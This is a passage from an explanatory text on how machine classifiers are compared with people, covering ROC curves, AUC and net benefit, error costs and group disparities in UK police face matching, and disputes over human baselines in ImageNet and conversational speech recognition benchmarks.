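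A person who answers only yes or no is a single point on this graph. Comparing that point with an arbitrary point on the classifier's curve confuses skill with caution. In the screening example, the classifier may have found fewer cases only because its developer set a high threshold. A better comparison lowers the threshold until the classifier's specificity is also 0.95, then compares sensitivities. If the classifier's sensitivity is then 0.90, it finds five more cases than the human for the same 495 false alarms, and is better however the two errors are weighted. If it is 0.75, the classifier misses ten more cases, and the human is better at that specificity. The original sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.99 are compatible with either result. The developer should choose the new threshold on separate data, because choosing the one that does best on the test data would overstate the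 classifier's accuracy.

People can also produce a curve if they grade their suspicion on a fine scale. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) plots one for radiologists who scored mammograms this way. But Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object to using such scales where doctors normally answer yes or no. Radiologists report a lung nodule as present or absent, so asking them for a score out of 100 tests them on something they never do at work.

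Oakden-Rayner and Palmer are more concerned with how researchers average several yes-or-no readers. The usual method takes the mean of their sensitivities and the mean of their specificities. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, but one raises an alarm more readily than the other. Both lie on the same ROC curve, but their average lies on the straight line between them, which runs below the curve because ROC curves bulge upwards. The "average doctor" therefore looks worse than either real one, while the classifier's own curve is not lowered in this way. A systematic review they cite found such averages, or figures derived from them, in at least 70% of publications that compared people with AI models.

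Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's remedy is to fit a summary curve through the readers' points, as medical statisticians do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. When the two applied it to a well-known comparison of a skin cancer classifier with 22 dermatologists, only four of the dermatologists were worse than the "average" one. The remedy is imperfect because they read most of their data off published graphs by eye, and because a fitted curve extends to operating points that no doctor in the study used.

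### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often reduce an ROC curve to the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for ranking classifiers, but it doesn't show how they would perform at the threshold someone uses in practice.

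Consider two invented classifiers whose ROC curves each consist of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The corner is at a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95 for classifier A, and at 0.95 and 0.65 for classifier B. Both have an AUC of 0.80. At these corners, A would miss 35 cases and raise 495 false alarms in the screening programme, while B would miss 5 and raise 3,465. A is the better choice unless a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an earlier warning that when curves cross like this, a summary over all possible cost ratios is worthless if the real ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing.

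The AUC also does not measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the area unchanged, but would ruin decisions based on the threshold rule. Flores and colleagues add the statistician David Hand's objection that, when scores are accurate probabilities, the AUC amounts to an average over many cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. The AUCs of two classifiers can therefore weight misses and false alarms differently, although the cost of missing a cancer does not depend on which program read the scan.

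Net benefit avoids this by starting from a threshold t that somebody has chosen for a reason. It is the number of true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false positives, usually divided by the number of people. At a threshold of 5%, the human reader in the screening example scores 85 − 495/19, or about 59 cases per 10,000 people, against 55 for the classifier. At 10%, the human scores 30 and the classifier 49. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to an 1884 publication by Peirce.

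People who can't agree on a threshold may still agree on a range. If one reader has the higher net benefit across the whole range, they don't need to agree on an exact threshold. If the readers' ranking reverses within the range, as it does here, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the costs over the plausible range only. They developed this method partly in response to critics of the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The Brier score averages over every possible cost ratio, including ones that no doctor would consider.

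### Mistakes among many categories

With more than two categories, each combination of a true category and a wrong answer can have its own cost. Elkan's general rule is to choose the answer j with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of j = Σₖ p(k) × C(j, k)

where p(k) is the probability that the true category is k, and C(j, k) is the cost of answering j when the truth is k. Suppose that a self-driving car's classifier gives an object by the road a 90% chance of being a tree and a 10% chance of being a person. If treating a person as a tree costs 100 and treating a tree as a person costs 1, then "tree" has an expected cost of 10 and "person" has one of 0.9. The car should act as if it had seen a person, although a tree is nine times as likely.

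ImageNet's 1,000 categories would require 999,000 of these costs, too many to set one by one. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) instead uses WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet took its categories. The paper scores the severity of a mistake by how far up the hierarchy one has to go to find a group that contains both the right category and the wrong answer. Confusing two breeds of terrier is a mild mistake because a group close above them contains both, while confusing a terrier with a teapot is severe because the first group that contains both is near the top. ImageNet classifiers made fewer mistakes over the 2010s, but the mistakes they still made were about as severe by this measure as before.

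The organisers of the ImageNet contest tried a hierarchical score in the early years but dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error. If every classifier makes the same mixture of mild and severe mistakes, a severity score is only a more complicated way of counting mistakes, which may explain why the measure fell out of use.

Average severity is also flawed, because a classifier can lower it by making more mistakes, as long as the new ones are mild. For example, 20 mistakes of severity 10 and 80 of severity 1 have an average severity of 2.8. Adding another 100 of severity 1 lowers the average to 1.9. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) demonstrates this flaw and finds that two of the methods Bertinetto and colleagues had proposed for reducing severity worked largely by adding mild mistakes. *Learning Hierarchy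 Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) therefore also counts the mistakes at each level of severity. Averaging severity over all photographs, with correct answers counted as zero, also removes the flaw.

A deeper problem is that distance in a hierarchy of nouns doesn't measure harm. Bertinetto and colleagues begin by remarking that it is better for a car to mistake a lamppost for a tree than a person for a tree. But WordNet groups people and trees together as organisms, and lampposts with artefacts, so their measure would rate the lamppost mistake as more severe. It would also rate confusing an edible mushroom with a poisonous relative as trivial. Distance is a reasonable stand-in for severity when people sort holiday photographs. Where a mistake can injure someone, people have to set the severity of the most important errors by hand.

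### Errors concentrated in one group

A total cost doesn't depend on who bears it. A hundred false alarms add up to the same total whether they are spread evenly over a population or all fall on one minority.

British police search a database of about 19 million custody photographs with a program that looks for faces resembling a suspect's. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the program (NPL, 2025). When the right person was in the database, the program found a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory also measured how often a search returned somebody when the right person wasn't in the database. At a lower setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4%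 for black men and 9.9% for black women.

If 95% of the people in a test were white and 5% were black women, these rates would give an overall false positive rate of about 0.5%, and few readers would suspect that the rate for black women was nearly 10%. Publishing results by group reveals the difference but doesn't settle what to do about it. Minimising the total harm from errors can still leave one group with a high rate, so anyone who thinks that concentrating errors on one group is wrong in itself needs an extra condition, such as a maximum rate for each group.

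### Confident errors and abstentions

A wrong answer given with 51% confidence lowers accuracy as much as one given with 99%. Scores based on probabilities distinguish the two: the Brier score gives a penalty of 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, gives penalties of 0.71 and 4.6. Flores and colleagues show that log loss puts more weight than the Brier score on situations in which one kind of error is much worse than the other, so it suits those situations.

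A classifier that estimates its uncertainty can also abstain and pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow published the classic rule for this in 1970. Suppose p is the probability that the case is positive, the penalty for an error is 1, and the penalty for abstaining is c. Answering "positive" then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it is better than abstaining only if p is above 1 − c. Answering "negative" is better than abstaining only if p is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c at 0.2, where the classifier answers if p is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and abstains in between.

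The same reasoning works with unequal penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 19 for a miss and 0.5 for a second opinion, and let p be the probability that a patient has the condition. The classifier should clear the patient if 19p is less than 0.5, which means p is below about 2.6%, and raise an alarm if p is above 50%. Everyone in between gets the second opinion. Without that option, the classifier would use a single threshold of 5%.

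Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a case's estimated probability falls, so estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision if both are above the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the difficulty when it objects that the rule needs exact probabilities and that nobody has these in practice. But a badly overconfident classifier will answer cases it should have refused. The alternative is to pick two points on the ROC curve directly, and some versions also limit the share of cases the classifier may refuse.

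It is harder to compare a classifier with people when the classifier can abstain. A classifier that skips the most difficult fifth of its cases will look more accurate on the rest than a doctor who had to answer them all. A fair test either lets the doctor skip a fifth too or penalizes the classifier for every case it skips.

### One error in every copy

Two doctors with the same accuracy usually miss somewhat different patients, so one can catch some of the other's mistakes. A second copy of a classifier can't catch the first copy's mistakes, because both give the same answer when run on the same scan with the same settings.

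Errors by different decision-makers can add up for one person. Suppose two firms each wrongly reject 10% of suitable job applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of suitable applicants are rejected by both. If the firms use the same classifier on the same CV, 10% are, though neither firm's accuracy has changed. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls it a systemic failure when everyone who decides about a person fails that person. It divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the mistakes were independent, which gives 10 for the shared classifier. The ratio would rarely be 1 for human recruiters either, because they share prejudices and training.

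Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen CVs, and cites Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if overall accuracy is high. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) expresses doubt that sharing an algorithm makes such exclusion more likely. It does find that using a variety of algorithms has an informational advantage, as long as the shared one is only as good as each of the others. Firms usually adopt a shared classifier because they think it is better, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that even if it is, the firms' decisions taken together can get worse.

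The cost formula misses the problem because it assumes that an error does the same harm wherever it occurs. An applicant's tenth wrongful rejection may do far more harm than the first, since it may remove the last chance of a job. One way to account for this is to treat all of a person's applications as one unit and assign a separate, higher cost to being rejected every time. One advantage of copies is that a developer who finds the error can correct it in all of them at once.

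### Who sets the costs

None of this theory determines how serious a miss or a false alarm is, and people can make mistakes even in tabulating the values. Elkan criticises a cost table supplied with a widely used set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's balance unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so the 1 is a missed profit, while the 5 is an actual loss. Mixing the two still leads to the right decision about each applicant, but it gives wrong totals when the bank compares one group of customers with another.

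Patients disagree about how many false positives are acceptable to save a life. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review of studies, describes an American survey from 2000 in which 80% of respondents said they would accept 100 false positives per life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. If one in ten of the misses in the screening example led to a death that treatment would have prevented, accepting 100 false positives per life would mean accepting 10 per miss, which favours the classifier, while accepting 500 would mean accepting 50 per miss, which favours the human. One weakness of the survey was that it included many people too young for screening. Women who have had a false positive also differ in how they see it. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 of them. For 5% it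 was the worst thing that had ever happened to them, yet 98% would attend screening again.

These patients would at least bear both kinds of error themselves. In face recognition, a missed match is a problem for the police and for victims of crime, while a false match is a problem for whoever it wrongly points to. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that in late 2024 police chiefs raised the match threshold on the national database to reduce the differences between groups. They reversed the decision soon afterwards, when forces complained about fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. These figures count wrong matches as well as right ones, so they don't show how many real suspects the police would have missed. The Home Office replies that trained officers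 check every match before anyone acts on it, which would make a false match less harmful than it looks.

No legal standard sets these thresholds. Police can lower them without judicial oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. In APCC (2025), some of the commissioners who oversee police forces complained that those in charge had known of the database's failings for some time without telling the affected communities. The people most exposed to false matches therefore had no say in how many false matches were acceptable in exchange for a lead.

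## Benchmark contests in image and speech recognition

Several well-known claims that machines match people at recognition came from benchmark contests, in which teams run their systems on the same test and an organiser scores them all by the same rule. The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010 and drew entries from more than fifty institutions. Each team received labelled photographs for training and unlabelled ones for the test, then sent its guesses to a server that held the answers. Because teams never saw the answers and every entry was tested on the same photographs, the contest was a good way to compare classifiers with one another.

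No people competed in the image or speech contests, so human accuracy was measured separately. For images, the human score came from a much smaller experiment with its own participants, interface and sample of photographs. In both fields, researchers have mostly accepted the machines' scores and argued about the human scores and the answer keys.

### Two annotators and 1,000 categories

For the ImageNet experiment, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories. The list followed the WordNet hierarchy, which grouped related categories such as motor vehicles, and showed 13 training photographs for each category. The annotator scrolled or searched by text and clicked on five categories. Each photograph took about a minute on average. Many took much less, but identifying a breed of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes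 of concentrated effort. At the average pace, the 1,500 photographs that annotator A1 labelled would have taken about 25 hours.

A1, the annotator with more practice, had a top-5 error of 5.1%, lower than GoogLeNet's 6.8%. A2, who labelled only 258 photographs, did clearly worse than the classifier. About half of A2's errors occurred because A2 never considered the right category, so much of the difference between the two annotators is probably due to practice.

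The researchers calculated that if A1 and GoogLeNet were equally accurate, a lead as large as A1's would occur by chance about 2.2% of the time. Their test treated the two scores as if they came from different photographs, but both came from the same set. The published totals imply that GoogLeNet alone was wrong on 72 photographs and A1 alone on 46, and a test based on these disagreements gives a probability of about 0.8%. A1's lead was therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs. However, A1 was only one person, and A2 did not outperform GoogLeNet.

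The researchers then went through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand and assigned causes to most of them.

| Cause of the error | Share of GoogLeNet's errors | Share of A1's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the photograph | 24% | 16% |
| Object very small or thin | 21% | none |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13% | none |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 6% | none |
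| Fine distinction, such as between dog breeds | 7% | 37% |
| Annotator unaware that the category existed | – | 24% |
| Too few examples to learn the category's range | – | 5% |

Most of the rest came from wrong labels, which affected about five photographs, and from rarer causes such as extreme close-ups and rotated pictures.

GoogLeNet often failed where most people would find the answer obvious, such as on a standing person wearing sunglasses or an ant on the stem of a flower. A1 could infer a small object from its surroundings, for example that a few feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. A1 typically made different errors. In 22 of the 76 errors, A1 had forgotten a category or had seen too few examples of it. A brown dog doesn't look like a Kelpie to someone whose 13 examples are all black. Without those 22 errors, A1's error rate would have been 3.6%. Russakovsky and colleagues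 expected that specialists in animals would also do much better on the fine distinctions. A1's error rate of 5.1% therefore reflects how much one person had learned about the categories as well as how well that person could see.

### How 5.1% became "human-level"

A few months later, a classifier beat that figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the contest's 100,000 test photographs. The score came from combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation photographs.

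The classifier's lead over A1 was about 0.16 percentage points. A1 had labelled only 1,500 photographs, so A1's 5.1% error rate has a margin of sampling error of about 1.1 points either way, seven times the lead. The results therefore can't show which was more accurate, even if A1 is an acceptable stand-in for people in general. A1's error rate also wasn't a limit on human accuracy, because more practice would probably have lowered it.

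The description of the human score had also become vaguer. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labelling interface, put a version of it online with the note that "our best annotators" reach about 5.1% after a lot of training, although the figure belongs to one annotator. In their paper, He and colleagues call it "the reported human-level performance", which sounds as if it describes people in general.

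He and colleagues qualify the claim in their paper's subtitle. They explain that the figure for human performance came from one trained annotator and a sample of 1,500 images, and that their result doesn't mean machine vision is better than human vision in general. On everyday objects, they write, machines still made obvious errors in cases that were trivial for people. Their classifier made no top-5 errors in 113 categories but missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. It could tell a komondor from other dogs, which few people can, but it failed on scenes that required understanding what was happening.

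### Five people and a second set of photographs

Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 and 2020 with five trained human labellers, multi-label scoring and photographs from two sources. For the answer key, they first collected the top predictions of 72 classifiers on 40,683 photographs, a total of 182,597 different answers, and three of the labellers marked each answer as valid or invalid. Those three then avoided the photographs for six months to reduce the risk of remembering them.

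All five then trained on a different set of validation photographs. They practised on the groups they found hardest, such as terriers, monkeys and insects, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about difficult cases and wrote a guide with detailed entries for 431 categories. In the test, they labelled 1,000 of the original validation photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The median time was 26 seconds a photograph, but one could take up to 40 minutes.

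The researchers also removed a bias against people. At first, the list of valid answers contained only labels that some classifier had guessed, so a person who correctly named an object that all 72 classifiers had missed would have lost a point. After the test, the labellers therefore reviewed the new answers mixed with classifiers' guesses, without being able to look up their own answers. This second review added valid labels to 531 of the 2,000 photographs.

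The scores for the 590 object categories are more informative than the overall scores, which also cover 410 categories of animals and other organisms.

| Multi-label accuracy | All categories, original | All categories, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
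| Mean of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Best of the five people | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Even the weakest human labeller beat the best classifier on objects in both sets. People and classifiers nearly tied overall on the original photographs because people did better on objects but worse on animals, especially dogs, which make up 118 of the 1,000 categories. With only ten dog categories, people would have won clearly, even with the same ability to recognise images. Shankar and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects.

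People scored about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original photographs, while the best classifier lost 5.9 points despite having trained on a billion Instagram photographs. This weakness could not have been seen in the contest. The people had practised only on original validation photographs, so they had no head start on the second set. Part of the drop that earlier researchers had reported came from the scoring. Even the best classifiers had lost about 11 points under top-1 accuracy, but the loss was between 5 and 8 under multi-label accuracy. The rest of the drop most likely arose because classifiers had become fitted to details of the original collection.

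Time may explain some of the human lead, since a classifier can't spend longer on a difficult photograph. But the people were also ahead on the original photographs that took them a median of a minute or less, which made up about three-quarters of the total. They scored between 97.6% and 99.5% on these, while the best classifier scored 96.2%.

### Where classifiers stand now

Newer classifiers have followed those tested in both experiments, GoogLeNet from 2014 and the best classifier of the 2020 experiment. *When does dough become a bagel?*, the review of remaining mistakes described earlier, started from classifiers that had passed 97% on a multi-label subset of ImageNet, which is about what the best of the five labellers scored. The photographs were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they make it likely that specialised classifiers have caught up with trained people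 on the original test as a whole. They don't show whether classifiers have also caught up on objects alone or on ImageNetV2, where the human lead was larger.

On the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues, three general-purpose models scored far below EVA-02's 91.4%: GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, Qwen3-VL 77.0% and Gemma 4 74.9%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2020 human scores, which were based on different labels, unless the five people's answers are rescored. But GPT-5.4 is about 14 points below the weakest labeller's 2020 score, a larger gap than the change of labels is likely to explain.

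The errors have also changed. GoogLeNet had trouble with pictures that a person would recognise by reading a word, such as a plain container labelled "face powder". On the 284 single-label photographs that call for reading, Qwen3-VL scored 91.6%, almost 16 points above its average for single-label photographs, while EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained only on labelled images, scored almost 7 points below its own. The old difficulty with toys, drawings and other imitations, which caused none of A1's errors, has persisted. All ten systems that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse on them, by between 1.3 points (Qwen3-VL) and 9.8 points (EfficientNetV2).

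A general model's score also depends heavily on how it has to answer. A specialised classifier can only return one of the 1,000 names, but a general model writes text. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared several formats on 31,250 photographs from 625 categories:

- In the strict format, the model received all 1,000 names, and any answer that didn't match one of them was wrong. LLaVA-OneVision, a freely available model, scored 52.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 81.3%.
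- In a more forgiving version, the researchers replaced an answer that was not on the list with the listed name closest to it in meaning. LLaVA-OneVision rose to 62.8% and GPT-4o to 82.4%.
- In the open format, the model saw no list, and the researchers matched whatever it wrote to the closest name. LLaVA-OneVision rose again, to 70.6%, but GPT-4o fell to 77.6%.

No single format suits every model, so a ranking in one format partly measures how well each model handles that format. The untrained annotators of 2014 had a similar problem, because they didn't know which names were available.

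Some researchers avoid the difficulty by giving the model a few names to choose from, one of them correct. This makes the test much easier. When Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong options with categories that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%. The choice of format explains a good part of why earlier studies disagreed about whether general models were much worse than specialised ones at classification.

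### Why corrected labels change the ranking

Wrong labels lower some classifiers' scores more than others, so correcting them can change the ranking as well as the scores. In the full relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, the three general models gained between 5.1 and 6.1 points. Models that learn by matching pictures to text gained between 2.3 and 3.0. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, and EVA-02 gained almost nothing.

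The partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues shows how this happens, because they also report how often each system was right under both sets of labels.

| | Right under the old labels | Right under the new labels | Right under both | Credit lost | Credit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 5.8 points | 5.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 72.8% | 3.6 points | 9.6 points |

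EVA-02's score barely moved, but only because two large changes cancelled out. On nearly 6% of the photographs, it had been credited for an answer that the annotators now judged wrong. Like other classifiers trained on ImageNet, it had learned the patterns in the original labels, including their mistakes. On photographs whose only valid label differs from the original one, EVA-02 ranked twelfth of 13 systems, with 26.8%, while GPT-4o ranked second, with 38.3%.

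The order changes only between systems that were already close and belong to different families. In the full relabelling, EfficientNetV2 scored 87.1% under the old labels and 88.2% under the corrected ones, while SigLIP2, one of the models that match pictures to text, rose from 85.8% to 88.4% and overtook it. Several such swaps occurred in the middle of the table, but EVA-02 stayed at the top and the general models stayed at the bottom.

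Part of the gain comes from a scoring choice. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of photographs that show no object from any category, which helped the lowest-scoring systems most. Volkov and colleagues left such photographs out and still found gains of 5 to 6 points for general models, so the effect doesn't depend on that choice. A more serious worry is that annotators now see suggestions from general models, which could pull the labels towards the answers such models tend to give. But the suggestions also help annotators catch real mistakes. When annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

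Wrong labels probably lower people's scores, as they do those of general models, so comparisons that used the original labels tended to overstate the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers relative to people. The 2014 study is a partial exception, because top-5 scoring kept many of the arbitrary labels from causing errors and the researchers found only five plainly wrong labels in their sample.

Accuracy on whole photographs doesn't measure object recognition alone, even when the labels are perfect. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and tested the systems on the cut-outs, which covered a third of the original picture on average. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Gemma 4, which had been 16 points behind, fell only to 59.7%, slightly ahead of EVA-02. Small cut-outs are hard for anyone, and specialised classifiers had trained on whole photographs, but a good part of the original accuracy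 still came from using the surrounding scene. People use the scene too, as A1 did with the quill, and whether that should count depends on what the test is for.

Newer tests built on the same categories inherit these faults. Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 photographs, contains at least 436 more mislabeled ones than it would at the error rate they found in ImageNet itself. Shankar and colleagues had checked the labels by hand, so the drop they measured isn't due to these mistakes.

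### Conversational speech

Speech recognition has gone through a similar dispute with a different measure. The word error rate compares a transcript with a reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number left out, I the number wrongly added, and N the number of words in the reference. If a speaker says "we did not go to the park" and the transcript has "we did go to a park", there is one deletion and one substitution in seven words, a rate of 29%. Dropping "not" costs exactly as much as writing "a" for "the". A transcript with many added words can have a rate above 100%.

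Claims of parity came first for speech read aloud from a script, which serves as a reliable answer key. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), which reviews these studies, gives the results for Deep Speech 2, a recogniser from 2015. Its error rates were 3.60% and 4.98% on two sets of newspaper sentences and 5.33% on passages from a collection called LibriSpeech, compared with 5.03%, 8.08% and 5.83% for paid online workers. Conversation has no script, so the answer key is a transcript that people made by listening, and any disagreement about what a speaker said, or about how to spell a grunt, counts as an error.

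The standard test of conversational speech recognition dates from 2000 and consists of English telephone calls. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss a set topic, while in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. For years, researchers quoted a human error rate of 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this number to a "personal communication" with no findable source, so they measured the human rate themselves.

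Microsoft, the researchers' employer, already paid a commercial firm to transcribe recordings every week, with one person writing the transcript and a second correcting it. One week, the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment. The transcribers heard the same short segments that the recogniser processed, one side of the conversation at a time. This helped them by separating the voices, but they couldn't hear the other speaker's replies. The transcribers' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the recogniser's were 5.8% and 11.0%.

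Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM found the human error rates suspiciously high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three transcribers work independently and a senior fourth check the results. The firm that supplied the transcribers chose all four for the quality of their past work and trained them in the conventions of the answer key. The first three listened to each recording three or four times and took 12 to 14 times the length of the audio. The fourth then listened once or twice more.

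| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, the dispute is about very small differences. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's winning margin of 0.1 points amounts to about 21 words. IBM obtained six transcripts, one from each of three transcribers before checking and one after. Microsoft's recogniser would have beaten one of the six, and IBM's would have beaten three. IBM's figure of 5.1% for human error somewhat understates typical human error, because it is the result of whichever transcriber did best on the test itself.

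Humans were more clearly ahead on CallHome, where even IBM's weakest transcriber made fewer errors than either recogniser before anyone had checked the transcripts. Saon and colleagues wrote that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They traced most of the difference between the two companies' human scores on CallHome to the Microsoft transcribers leaving out many more words than IBM's best.

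Both human scores are valid, but they measure different things. Microsoft measured professionals "going about their normal everyday business", as Xiong and colleagues put it, which is a fair standard for a customer who would otherwise buy that service. IBM measured what selected transcribers can do with careful instructions and more time, which is closer to a test of human ability. An earlier study of similar recordings found the same kind of spread, with disagreement between transcribers of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful work and 9.6% for quick work. The word "parity" in a paper's title doesn't indicate which standard the machine met.

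Saon and colleagues also pointed out that recognisers had an advantage on Switchboard. Of its 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, and recognisers are good at memorising how a particular voice sounds. The training data also consisted almost entirely of conversations between strangers. The move to CallHome was therefore a distribution shift for the recognisers, much as ImageNetV2 was for image classifiers, and people again coped better.

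Eight years after IBM's measurement, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* puts human error on read and spontaneous speech at "as low as 5.8%" and notes that other studies use this figure as a benchmark. IBM's best transcriber had already achieved a lower error rate on conversation, and so had the online workers on one of the two sets of newspaper sentences.

### Which words each side gets wrong

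On the telephone calls, people and recognisers both made most of their mistakes on short, unstressed words. Xiong and colleagues found the two groups' errors substantially equivalent, except on hesitations such as "um" and sounds that signal attention, such as "uh-huh". These sounds are short and alike, but a speaker says "um" to keep their turn and a listener says "uh-huh" to encourage the speaker to go on, so confusing them can misrepresent who was agreeing with whom.

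Saon and colleagues listed the most common errors made by their recogniser and by the best transcriber, and the lists partly overlap. On CallHome, the recogniser most often confused "was" with "is" and "him" with "them". The transcriber also confused "was" with "is", but most often confused a hesitation with "oh", in 28 cases. Many of those 28 are disagreements about how to write down a noise and don't affect what a reader learns from the transcript. The recogniser left out "I" and "it" 46 times each. The transcriber left out "I" most often, 20 times, and left out "not" 13 times. Some of the missing "not"s may only reflect how contractions such as "don't" appear in the answer key, but a real omission would reverse the meaning of a sentence.

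What people attend to in speech also depends on why they are listening. *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 297 people listened to an utterance, replied to it and then transcribed it. Their transcripts differed systematically from the output of speech recognisers because they kept some kinds of word and omitted others. The paper proposes a weighted error rate that counts each word according to how much attention people give to its part of speech. This would be a better measure than the ordinary error rate for a program that has to answer spoken questions, but a poor one for court transcripts. Participants may also have omitted some words simply because they forgot them while composing their replies.

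### Noise, number plates and an unfamiliar voice

Recent speech recognisers do much better than those of 2017, and in some kinds of noise they now outperform ordinary listeners. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, played English sentences in noise to 20 people and seven recognisers. The noise ranged from slightly more powerful than the speech to a tenth as powerful. Listeners could pause and replay the recordings, which lasted 11 seconds on average.

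| Share of words right (word accuracy) | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20 listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet, a small older recogniser | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2, an older and larger one | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

On clean speech, all the recognisers and listeners in the table score within four points of each other. In noise, the two older recognisers do much worse than the listeners, while the two strongest make less than half as many errors as the listeners. A test using only clean recordings would not have shown nearly all of these differences. The strongest recognisers were trained on very large collections of speech, some of it noisy, and they use learned language patterns to fill in what the noise covers.

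The paper's claim that the Whisper and Parakeet models beat people in every setting is slightly overstated. Whisper Base was slightly less accurate than the listeners in noise and much less accurate on some recordings processed with noise-reduction software. The listeners were also not professional transcribers, and each heard only three noisy recordings.

The averages also hide how bad the worst failures were, because de Oliveira and colleagues counted any accuracy below zero as zero. This was a reasonable way to keep a few extreme results from dominating the average. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, which in a larger set of recordings produced a word accuracy of −2,061%, or more than twenty errors for every word spoken. Whisper models left out the fewest words and, in the loudest noise, added the most, including words that nobody had said. The listeners had instructions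 to mark speech they couldn't understand. A reader who sees such a mark can go back to the recording, but nothing in the transcript shows that a phrase was invented.

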